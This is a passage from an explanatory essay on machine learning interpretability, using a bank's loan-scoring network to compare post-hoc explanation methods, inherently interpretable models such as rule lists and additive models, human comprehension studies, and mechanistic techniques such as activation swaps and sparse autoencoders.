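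Her last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the network, does not follow, because the bank can check the network's accuracy on new loans without an explanation. If the explanation is doubtful, though, the bank can't use it as evidence that the network makes decisions for good reasons.

### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps serve a narrower purpose than a surrogate for a whole model, so logic alone cannot show that they fail, and researchers have had to test them.

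Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. The images included photographs, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

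The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which is the usual pixel-by-pixel sensitivity map, and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for local patterns). Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed, however much of the network was random, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any network.

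Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In one example, the shape of a bird remained visible in its map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But randomising had scrambled the signs of the pixel scores, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs counted. Anyone judging by eye would have missed this change. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews these experiments and illustrates the problem with the digit zero, for which many methods drew sensible-looking maps even though the network did no better than random guessing.

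Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't explain what the network learned. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network somehow, and it may still misrepresent what the network used.

Researchers still run the test, now also on models designed to be readable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer version to HiT, an image classifier that people are meant to be able to interpret patch by patch. HiT's maps changed a great deal as its weights became random, as they should. It makes sense to hold such models to the same test, given Jacovi and Goldberg's warning, repeated by Madsen and colleagues, that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it.

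### Explanations that contradict each other

A bank that applies several explanation methods to the same decision may get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use LIME, SHAP and similar tools. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

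The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven input variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the variables that the other ranked high. The methods agreed less on news articles. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. For photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

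Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

When explanation methods disagree, more than one may be right, because they may measure different things. For example, a linear model might lower the score by 0.5 for each late payment, with the average applicant having 0.4 late payments. For someone with no late payments, the gradient is −0.5, because one more late payment would lower the score by that much. SHAP gives −0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.2, because the clean record puts this person above average. Another popular method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 0. All three numbers are correct, but they will seem contradictory to a data scientist who reads each as "the importance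 of late payments."

The pattern Krishna and colleagues found fits this reading. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. Different questions probably don't explain all of the disagreement, though. It was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, and the researchers suspect that the methods have more trouble finding the true explanation of a complicated model.

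One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to train the model so that the methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this and lets developers choose how much agreement they want. Practitioners get more consistent explanations, but the training changes the model, and two methods can agree on a false explanation.

### A proof that some scores cannot answer the question

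Even without approximation errors, SHAP scores may not tell the applicant what she wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that people usually count in their favour. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between this applicant's output and the average output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

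A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, the score of a variable depends only on that variable's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. (For Integrated Gradients the "average" is usually a single reference input, such as a black image.)

The theorem covers model classes flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks. It proves that these scores cannot be used to predict, better than random guessing, how the model would respond to a change in one variable near the present case, including whether raising the variable would raise or lower the output.

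A model with one input variable shows why, because completeness fixes that variable's score as the applicant's output minus the average. Say the variable is debt, the network gives the applicant a 38% probability of repayment, and the average is 70%. Debt then scores −32 points, regardless of what the network outputs for slightly different debts. In one such network, cutting her debt from 45% to 40% of income might raise the probability to 50%. In another, it might lower it to 30%. Her debt has the same SHAP score in both networks, so the obvious advice to reduce it would hurt her chances in the second.

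People use the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) close to zero were taken to mean that a rule had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. A score of zero does not guarantee that.

The "random guessing" result describes the worst case over every model in the class, and someone who knew that the model was linear would do much better. The networks that banks actually train might also be less extreme than the ones in the proof. But the researchers also report failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

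Their alternative is much cruder. The user decides exactly what she wants to know, then runs the model many times to find out. To learn whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision, the bank lowers the debt in the applicant's record step by step and watches the output. It might then tell the applicant, "With debts at 40% of your income and everything else the same, the network would have approved you." This statement is true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network. Rudin's dilemma does not cover explanations of this kind. They do have limits. The bank learns how the network responds but not how it computes the response, and a real person who pays off a debt may change other entries in her record too.

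*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, a position paper from June 2026, says that the instability of post-hoc methods cannot be fixed. Two nearly identical applicants can receive very different explanations, which the paper attributes to approximating a complex function with a simpler one. It offers no new experiments, and the claim seems too strong. A surrogate fitted to a wider neighbourhood changes more slowly from one applicant to the next, although it follows the network less closely. If the network behaves differently for two similar applicants, faithful explanations should differ too. A model's owner can also manipulate explanations to hide what the model relies on.

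### A defence from scientific practice

Oh accepts much of this evidence, including the impossibility theorems, but still defends post-hoc explanation as a way of doing science. Oh distinguishes between the natural phenomenon, the model that learns to predict it, and the explanation of the model. Critics such as Rudin compare the explanation with the model, but Oh argues that scientists mostly want to know how the explanation relates to the phenomenon.

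The argument relies on two ideas. The first, "mediated understanding", is that scientists can gain knowledge from a model without directly seeing how it works, by combining its behaviour with an explanation method, expertise in the field and empirical tests. The second, "bounded factivity", is that an explanation may be partly false, as many useful scientific models are, so long as scientists state its limits and test what it suggests.

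Oh's one case study is work by Klein and colleagues on type 2 diabetes. They trained networks to detect the disease in stained slices of human pancreas and used attribution methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network concentrated on two less-studied types of hormone cell and on nerve tissue, rather than on the beta cells at the centre of most accounts of the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance from the islets (the clusters of hormone cells) to the nearest fat cells and found that it was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. It is still a hypothesis that fat cells disturb the islets, but the measured difference in distance would stand even if every saliency map in the study misdescribed the network.

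This is a good argument for using explanations as a source of hypotheses, but it does not show that they are true to the model. Oh's direct answer to Rudin is weaker. Oh points out that an interpretable model is itself only a simplification of the world, and asks why people who accept that imperfect match should not accept one between an explanation and a model. The two mismatches have different consequences. If the bank's additive table fits the world badly, it makes bad predictions, but everyone can see how it arrived at them. If an explanation fits the network badly, people are mistaken about why the bank refused someone. A biologist can check what an explanation suggests against more tissue, but the applicant is asking about the network, so she can't check her explanation against a fact about the world, such as whether late payers default more often.

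Oh also compares post-hoc explanations with those of human experts, who often cannot say how they reached a judgement and make up plausible reasons afterwards, yet are still listened to. This comparison alone would be a weak argument for post-hoc explanations, but Oh adds that people can question an AI system systematically in a way that they can't question a mind. The bank can put the same applicant through its network a thousand times with one detail changed, but it can't repeat the test this way with a loan officer, because the officer would remember the applicant.

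That advantage requires access to the model. Oh explicitly excludes proprietary systems such as COMPAS and generative models such as chatbots. Oh also admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet, so nobody can say how inaccurate an explanation can be and still be acceptable. For a loan, the bank could at least state which records it had checked. It might tell the applicant that it varied her late payments from none to five, kept the rest of her record unchanged, and found that the network approved her with none or one and refused her with two or more. This statement would make no claim about other applicants, and she could ask an auditor to repeat the test.

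## Whether interpretable models are accurate enough and can be understood

If the bank lends by its additive table, nobody needs an explanation of the network. But the table must predict repayment about as well as the network does, and the people who read it must understand it. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily falls as interpretability rises. She illustrates the myth with a graph from a 2016 call for proposals by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The graph shows the most accurate kinds of model as the hardest to explain, but it has no scale on either axis and is not based on data.

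Her own claim is fairly narrow. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally well on properly prepared structured data with meaningful variables, such as debts and late payments.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Her best-known example comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the rule list d that minimises

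R(d) = (share of training cases that d misclassifies) + λ × (number of rules in d)

As before, λ is the penalty for each rule, so at 0.01 each rule has to lower training error by one percentage point. For the COMPAS data, the researchers set λ to 0.005. Each training set held about 6,200 people, so an extra rule had to correct the predictions for about 31 of them.

Trying every possible list is hopeless. With 122 candidate conditions, the researchers estimate that checking all lists of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. CORELS instead builds lists rule by rule and drops a beginning as soon as no continuation of it can win. Suppose the best list so far has R = 0.35, and the first four rules of another list already misclassify 34% of all the cases. Those four rules cost 0.02, so every list that begins with them has an R of at least 0.36, and the algorithm can skip them all. On the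 COMPAS data it found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that no other list was better on the training cases. One of the lists it found is:

- IF age 18–20 AND male, THEN predict arrest
- ELSE IF age 21–23 AND 2–3 prior offences, THEN predict arrest
- ELSE IF more than 3 prior offences, THEN predict arrest
- ELSE predict no arrest

The researchers split the records of 6,907 people from Broward County into ten parts and tested rule lists on each part after training them on the other nine. The lists, which had three or four rules each and differed slightly in their age bands, correctly predicted 66.5% of the test cases on average. COMPAS correctly predicted 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge within two years. Accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points from one part to another, so the two were effectively tied. When the researchers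 let the algorithm use race as well, none of the best lists included it. A list of two rules, using only age and prior offences, did about as well.

This is good evidence that courts gain little accuracy from the secrecy of COMPAS or from its roughly 130 questions. It is weaker evidence about complicated models, because COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. The lists also had an advantage, since CORELS learned them from Broward County's own records, which COMPAS predates. The comparison also reduced COMPAS's ten-point score to a yes or no, so it didn't test whether COMPAS ranks people better within each of those two groups.

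The more relevant comparison is with eight other algorithms in the same experiment, including random forests (averages of many decision trees) and support vector machines. Their accuracies also didn't differ significantly from that of CORELS. But they received only 13 yes-or-no variables, such as whether a person was between 18 and 20, so they had little detail to use. All the methods were wrong about a third of the time. Angelino and colleagues suggest that current justice data cannot support highly accurate predictions. When data are that poor, simple models can more easily match the accuracy of complex ones.

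The methods did not perform equally on every dataset. On New York records of police stops, the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon. Logistic regression and two more complex methods caught the largest share of weapons but also wrongly flagged the most people. CORELS missed more weapons but wrongly flagged fewer people. Which is better depends on how bad it is to miss a weapon compared with wrongly flagging someone.

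### Why a good simple model may exist

Rudin doesn't argue that the world is simple. Her argument is that a limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and that one of them may well be readable. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. For a class of models F and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

{f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}

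where L̂ is the average loss on the training data and f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the bank's best network misclassifies 20% of past loans and θ is 0.01, the set contains every network in the class that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

If 1,000 of 100,000 complicated models are in the set, the ratio is 1%. When 526 of the 100,000 are chosen at random as the simple ones, each has a 99% chance of being outside the set, so the chance that all of them are outside it is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. At least one simple model is therefore almost certainly about as accurate as the best complicated one. If the ratio were 0.1%, the researchers would need 5,156 simple models to be equally sure.

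The bank still has to find that model from limited records. The theorem says that, with high probability, the training error of the best simple model is at most

L(f*) + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

Here L(f*) is the error of the best complicated model on new cases, γ is the margin, b is the largest possible loss, n is the number of records and ε is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 10,000 records, a margin of one percentage point and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 1.5 points. The best simple model's training error is then at most 2.5 points above the best complicated model's error on new cases. This training error is also unlikely to be much lower than the simple model's own error on new cases, because with only 526 candidates, few can fit the records by luck. A matching lower bound puts the training error at most 2.4 points below the best complicated model's error.

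The weak step is the assumption that the simple models are picked at random from the larger class, which Semenova and colleagues themselves call artificial. Readable models may all be in one part of that class, far from the accurate ones. "Simple" in this theorem also means only that the models come from a class with fewer members, so a simple model need not be readable.

Another of their theorems replaces the random choice with two assumptions: every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and models that are close together have similar losses. A large set has room for many separate neighbourhoods, each containing a simple model, so there are many simple and accurate models. The researchers admit that most such conditions are hard to check in practice.

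The first assumption also becomes harder to meet with a readable model as the number of variables grows. Semenova and colleagues list a result on approximating smooth functions with step functions, which, like a decision tree's predictions, are constant within each of N regions. The error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of input variables. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many regions with three variables and 1,024 times as many with ten. A step function with that many regions may still count as simple in the mathematics, but it is too large for anyone to read.

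The theorems thus make an accurate readable model plausible but don't show that the bank has one. Rudin and colleagues recommend an easy practical test, which is to run several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search for a readable model is worthwhile. However, they may also perform similarly because they have all missed the same pattern. Semenova and colleagues made models gradually more complex on 52 public datasets, and in all 52 the error first fell and then stayed roughly level.

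A large Rashomon set can also mean that an applicant's outcome depends on which of several similarly accurate models the bank uses. Two models that are each right 80% of the time can disagree about as many as 40% of applicants if they make their mistakes on different people. If the bank replaces its network with an equally accurate table, it may therefore refuse people it would have approved using the network.

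### Additive models, boosted trees and foundation models

For tables of data, the usual opponents of readable models are boosted trees, which add up hundreds of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Additive models can only compete with them if they include some combinations of variables, so most modern ones have the form

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

People can plot each pair term as a map with one variable on each axis. But pair terms can only approximate an effect that depends on three variables together, such as when debts are dangerous mainly for people with both an irregular income and no savings. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are less accurate where many variables interact, but still competitive on tabular data, especially small tables.

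Additive models have performed respectably in recent work. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested one made of smooth curves on TALENT, a benchmark of several hundred tables. The model ranked in the top third, against 29 other methods for predicting numbers and 32 for predicting categories. However, it may include higher-order terms, which are harder to plot than pairwise terms.

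Some boosted trees are also additive models. A tree of depth two splits the data on one feature and then on another. It might split on debts first, then on late payments if the debts are high and on income if they are low. That tree equals a function of debts and late payments plus a function of debts and income. A sum of thousands of such trees therefore has only terms with at most two features, which people can plot. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) reports that such ensembles can predict better than the explainable boosting machine, the popular additive model.

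Whether people can read the resulting plots is less certain. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the explainable boosting machine's pair terms are too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill whose sides may differ in slope. On six benchmarks, it performed as well as standard additive models without pair terms and slightly worse than those with them.

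Tabular foundation models have since raised the standard that readable models have to meet. Such a model is a large neural network that its makers train once, usually on artificial tables. Without retraining it, a bank can feed in its past loans and their outcomes together with a new application, and the network predicts the new loan's outcome. In the first results from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tables, the foundation model TabPFNv2 ranked below the best-tuned boosted trees but came first on 11 tables, more than any method ranked above it.

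That changed within about a year. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which makes the TabPFN models, foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard tables. The best version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the strongest conventional method in 96% of comparisons on TabArena. On TALENT, where the additive model had reached the top third, TabPFN-3.5 beat the strongest conventional method 91% of the time. These are a company's claims about its own product, but in *TabAbax* (2026), Cheng, Gao and colleagues rank TabPFN-3.5 above their own competing foundation model on a second, harder benchmark.

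However, a method can win 96% of comparisons by tiny margins. TabArena also measures how far each method's error is from the best on each table. In 2025, the best method's error was on average 8.3% lower than that of LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree program, after LightGBM had been tuned and several versions of it combined. If that held for the bank's loans, an error of 20% would fall to about 18.3%, or about 170 fewer mistakes in 10,000 applications, which would matter to a bank. But the 8.3% compares LightGBM with the best method for each table, and no single model is the best on all of them.

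The bank also uses past loans to predict future ones, but standard benchmarks mix old and new records. Prior Labs concedes that tuned conventional networks still lead on large tables, on records from later periods and on groups absent from training. Additive models may have an advantage when new records differ from the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared theirs with LightGBM on test records that differed systematically from the training records, and report that the additive form helped. To choose between an additive model and a foundation model, the bank would have to test both on loans made after the training period.

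Rudin also objects that all such rankings compare algorithms on fixed datasets, whereas analysts who understand a model can also improve the data, as her team did for New York's power grid. In that project, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and correcting the data improved the predictions much more. This is only one project, and a foundation model would also benefit from corrected data, but its users might never notice what needed correcting.

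Foundation models therefore weaken the claim that complexity does not improve accuracy on tabular data. An organisation that wants to rely on that claim now has to compare its interpretable model with a foundation model, because matching or beating a random forest is no longer enough.

### Images, sound and text

Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains in accuracy in image recognition. If a bird in a photograph moves slightly to the left, almost every pixel changes but the species doesn't, so neither a list of rules about single pixels nor an additive model of pixels can cope. Sound is difficult for the same reason, since a second of recorded speech is thousands of air pressure measurements, none of which means anything alone. For such inputs, a person or a network first has to derive meaningful quantities from the raw data.

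The prototype networks that classify birds rely on an ordinary deep network for this. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as the networks her colleagues derived them from, though harder to train. Since only their last stage is readable, this result supports the weaker claim that designers can add such a stage with little loss of accuracy.

Developers of language models face a similar choice. In their survey of explanation methods for language, Madsen and colleagues describe networks that answer a question about a paragraph by first writing a small program, for example one that finds certain passages, filters them and picks the largest number. Anyone can read the program, but it may remain unclear how the network came to write it. They also note that larger language networks have generally performed better, which gives developers a reason to keep building them. Language models trained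 to be interpretable, such as Guide Labs', have to compete with these larger networks.

Tables and text also overlap, because many organisations keep names, addresses and notes in their tables. On a benchmark of 108 such tables, Prior Labs reports that its best model beat XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, in 98% of comparisons. If the bank's loan officers write useful comments in their files, a three-column table will leave them out. The bank could ask its officers to record the same facts in fixed categories, but only if it knows which facts matter.

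### From a transparent model to an understood one

Lipton argues that a linear model with thousands of weights is no easier to understand than a compact neural network. Designers can also make a linear model hard to understand if they improve its accuracy by using elaborate input variables that nobody can interpret. Even a single weight can mislead. In one of Lipton's examples, vaccination appears to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity, because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

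Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, generalise the point. They argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a model. One of their examples is a linear model with very few terms, each a coordinate from an embedding (a list of numbers that a network uses to represent something like a text). People can see the whole formula without understanding it. They also say that whether a model is interpretable depends on the reader. A credit analyst may understand a model that the applicant can't.

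Readers can misunderstand small models too. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people looking at a decision tree tended to name the variable tested first as the most important. Suppose the bank's tree first tests whether an applicant rents her home. It then rejects renters whose debts exceed 40% of their income and everyone else whose debts exceed 42%. Renting changes the decision only for the few applicants whose debts fall between 40% and 42%, but many readers would still think it matters most, even though they can see every rule in the tree.

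Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people must verify claims of inherent interpretability, and doing so therefore requires two checks. The first is whether the model computes what its display shows. For the additive table, this takes a few minutes of arithmetic. For a prototype network, someone must also check that feathers the network scores as similar look similar to a person. The second is whether readers draw the right conclusions, which researchers can only learn by testing readers.

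Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, ran such a test with 200 people online. They used two transparent models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, and explained them in four ways: the model's own structure, a map showing which inputs lead to which decision, a counterfactual, and a ranking of the variables by importance. All the explanations were accurate. For each one, participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and one that it gave no information about. For instance, a reader might learn from a counterfactual that $1,000 less debt would have led to approval, and wrongly conclude that debt is the most important variable.

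Participants understood the map and the importance ranking best, but they also drew more false conclusions from those two than from the others. Those who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits. The model's own structure misled fewer people, but fewer understood it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to satisfy applicants by publishing the model. Xuan and colleagues also review a study of a university admissions system. Showing people how the algorithm worked improved their scores on a test of understanding, but they didn't feel they understood it better.

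*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports the most worrying result for the case for readable models. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two variables or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-variable model were better at guessing what it would predict, but the researchers did not find that they followed its predictions more closely.

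Some of the apartments were odd, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model got their prices badly wrong. People who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than people who saw only the predictions. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment itself.

If the same is true of loan officers, showing them the table with every application might make them worse at catching its mistakes. Apartment pricing by anonymous participants differs greatly from professional lending, and the participants had no part in building the model. But defenders of readable models often promise that people will see when a model has gone wrong, so they need evidence for this from professionals at work.

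### When a named concept carries something else

People can also misread concept bottleneck models because of concept leakage. The network estimates each named concept as a number, and that number can encode information unrelated to the concept.

Suppose the bank's model uses its two concepts, "steady income" and "overstretched", to compute a score of 0.8 × steady income − 1.1 × overstretched, and the bank approves applicants who score above zero. Two applicants have equally steady jobs, and both get 0.5 for "overstretched". The network's input includes their payslips, which show their addresses, and in training it learned that people in one district default more often. It therefore gives one applicant 0.95 for steady income and the other, who lives in that district, 0.65. Their scores are 0.21 and −0.03, so the bank approves the first and refuses the second. To the loan officer, the second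 applicant appears to have a less steady income, but the difference comes from the address.

The model has no side channel, so the whole decision passes through the named concepts. Leakage arises because training rewards accurate loan predictions, and a number between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. The bank could round each estimate to 0 or 1. Both applicants would then count as having a steady income, and if the other estimates stayed as they were, both would get loans. But rounding also discards real differences of degree, which may make the model less accurate.

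People with reliable concept labels can look for leakage by checking whether the network's estimates for applicants with the same true label still depend on where those applicants live. They can also train a second model on the true labels alone. If it gets 75% of loans right and the bottleneck model gets 80%, the extra five points come from something the labels don't record. Some of that information may be legitimate, such as how steady an applicant's income is, so the gap is a reason to investigate rather than proof of leakage.

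### What readers found in the pneumonia data

Readable models have also exposed mistakes that could have killed people. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, while logistic regression scored 0.77.

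A colleague had trained a rule-based model on the same records, and one of its rules predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors knew that it would be absurd to base treatment on this rule. The pattern arose because hospitals had often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A model that learned this pattern would have been accurate on the records but would have advised sending some of the most vulnerable patients home. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too. They could have removed that one pattern, but they feared there were others like it that nobody had found, so they recommended logistic regression instead.

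Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, with terms for pairs of variables, to records of about 14,000 patients. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they compared, and it again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. This effect was a separate term, so doctors could inspect and change it. Deleting the term might not fully remove the effect, because other variables correlated with asthma might account for part of it after retraining.

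An analyst with a neural network could have found the asthma problem by changing that entry in a patient's record and watching the prediction, but only if somebody had first thought of asthma. The doctors found the rule while reading a list they had no particular reason to suspect. People can inspect the parts of a readable model before they have a question in mind, and this is its clearest advantage over the query-by-query explanations that survived the objections to post-hoc methods.

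The difference in their tasks probably explains much of why the doctors succeeded and the apartment participants did worse. The doctors examined a whole model before anyone used it, and they knew a great deal about pneumonia. The participants worked through one apartment after another while also monitoring the model. Readability seems most useful to experts who audit a model in advance, though even they can miss an error that fits their expectations.

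Readers can also see what an interpretable model leaves out. Rudin mentions that the COMPAS score does not include how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge with the three-rule list could see such an omission at once and allow for it.

### Explaining a readable model

Most people affected by a readable model will still need somebody to explain it to them. A large decision tree needs a program to pick out the branch that applies, and a table needs someone to put the relevant rows into words. Sokol and Vogt therefore think the line between building interpretable models and explaining opaque ones is blurry. They care about where an explanation gets its information. If a program finds a counterfactual by comparing two neighbouring branches of the bank's own tree, the result is true of the tree even though the program ran after training, but this isn't guaranteed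 if the program uses a surrogate. Rudin likewise accepts that a logical model can be large as long as the part that decides each case is small.

But the guarantee is easy to lose. If an analyst smooths a jagged curve in the bank's additive model before showing it to the regulator, the regulator sees a surrogate for the curve the model uses, and Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to it. Koike's approach avoids this by requiring the model itself to use the simple shapes that people will see.

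Even an exact explanation involves choosing which facts to give. The bank can truthfully tell the refused applicant that her late payments counted most against her, taking 1.2 points off her score while her debts took off 0.9. It can also truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with one late payment instead of two, or with debts below 40% of her income. The debt threshold is probably the most useful to her, because she may be able to pay off some debt but can't undo a late payment.

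## Whether reading the internals escapes the objection

Rudin's dilemma assumes that an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. Mechanistic interpretability seems not to need a second model. An analyst can overwrite a number inside the bank's network and watch how the output changes. She is then experimenting on the network itself, and she may find that she was wrong about what that number does.

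She is also looking for something that imitation can't establish. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A program that sums the numbers from 1 to 100 by a formula is behaviourally faithful to one that adds them one by one, but not explanatorily faithful.

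### Testing a claim about one part of a network

Suppose the analyst thinks that four neurons in the bank's network hold the ratio of debts to income, and that the later layers get the ratio from them. She can test this in five steps (the numbers are again fictitious):

1. She runs the network on the refused applicant, who owes 45% of her income. The output is 38%, as before.
2. She runs it on a second applicant, who owes 25%, and notes the activations of the four neurons.
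3. She works out a prediction. If she is right, giving the four neurons the second applicant's values should have the same effect as lowering the first applicant's debts to 25% of her income. She edits the record in that way, runs the network and gets 57%.
4. She goes back to the original record and runs the network again, but overwrites the four activations with the values from step 2. The later layers calculate as usual.
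5. She compares the new output with 57%.

An output of 55% would support her claim, but 41% would mean that only 3 of the expected 19 points pass through those neurons, so the network must also represent the debts elsewhere. She also needs a control, such as another applicant who owes 45% but has no late payments. Swapping in this person's values should leave the output at 38%. If it rises, the four neurons carry information about late payments too.

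Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a score for this, interchange intervention accuracy, which is 1 when every swap has the effect the proposed explanation predicts.

This test uses no surrogate, so Rudin's first premise doesn't hold for it. A claim that passes is true of the network on the records tested, but it doesn't cover what the other neurons do or how the network handles records unlike these.

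The test has its own weakness, because it may put the network in a state that no real applicant would produce. In step 4, the four neurons indicate debts of 25% while other parts of the network may still indicate 45%. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute about such swaps. Makelov and colleagues warned that they can activate pathways that are normally inactive, making a part appear to do a job it never does in practice. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for a bank that wants to modify its network, but the applicant doesn't learn what the network did with her record.

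### The error in a sparse autoencoder

The analyst also had to know which neurons to overwrite, and usually nobody does. Most researchers therefore look for learned features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the explanation again depends on a second model.

Let a again be the activations at one layer. The SAE first encodes them and then decodes the result:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

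The encoding line computes how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, which switches many features off. The decoding line multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its strength and adds them all up. The SAE learns the matrices W and the constants b by minimising the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many features at once. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit how many features can be active. SAEs usually have far more features than the layer has activations, because researchers suspect that networks store more properties than they have neurons, with each property stored as a direction. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B,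 a small language model from Google with 2,304 activations per layer.

The reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty can conflict. Suppose a layer has two activations, a = (2.5, 1.9), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), with λ = 0.1. Using the first two features at strengths 2.5 and 1.9 gives a perfect reconstruction and a penalty of 0.44. Using only the third feature, at strength 3, gives a reconstruction of (2.4, 1.8), with a squared error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.32. Training favours the second solution because its total is lower, so it leaves an error even though a perfect reconstruction was available.

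This error, e = a − â, brings back part of Rudin's dilemma. If it were always zero, the bank could run its network on the features alone, but otherwise the network uses information that the features leave out. One SAE trained by Korznikov and colleagues, with about 160 features active at a time, captured 85% of the variance in the activations. The other 15% doesn't correspond to 15% of the network's decisions, since information that accounts for little variance may still change the decision in a close case.

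The bank can at least measure how much the missing part affected one applicant's result by feeding â instead of a to the later layers and reading the output. If the probability moves from 38% to 39%, the features contain nearly everything that led to her refusal. If it moves to 52%, the network refused her because of something the SAE left out, and no explanation based on the SAE's features can account for the decision. But as with a surrogate, a matching output doesn't show that anyone has labelled the features correctly.

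### Anthropic's replacement model

An SAE describes what a network represents at one layer, but not how the network computed it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also tried to describe the steps of the computation. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

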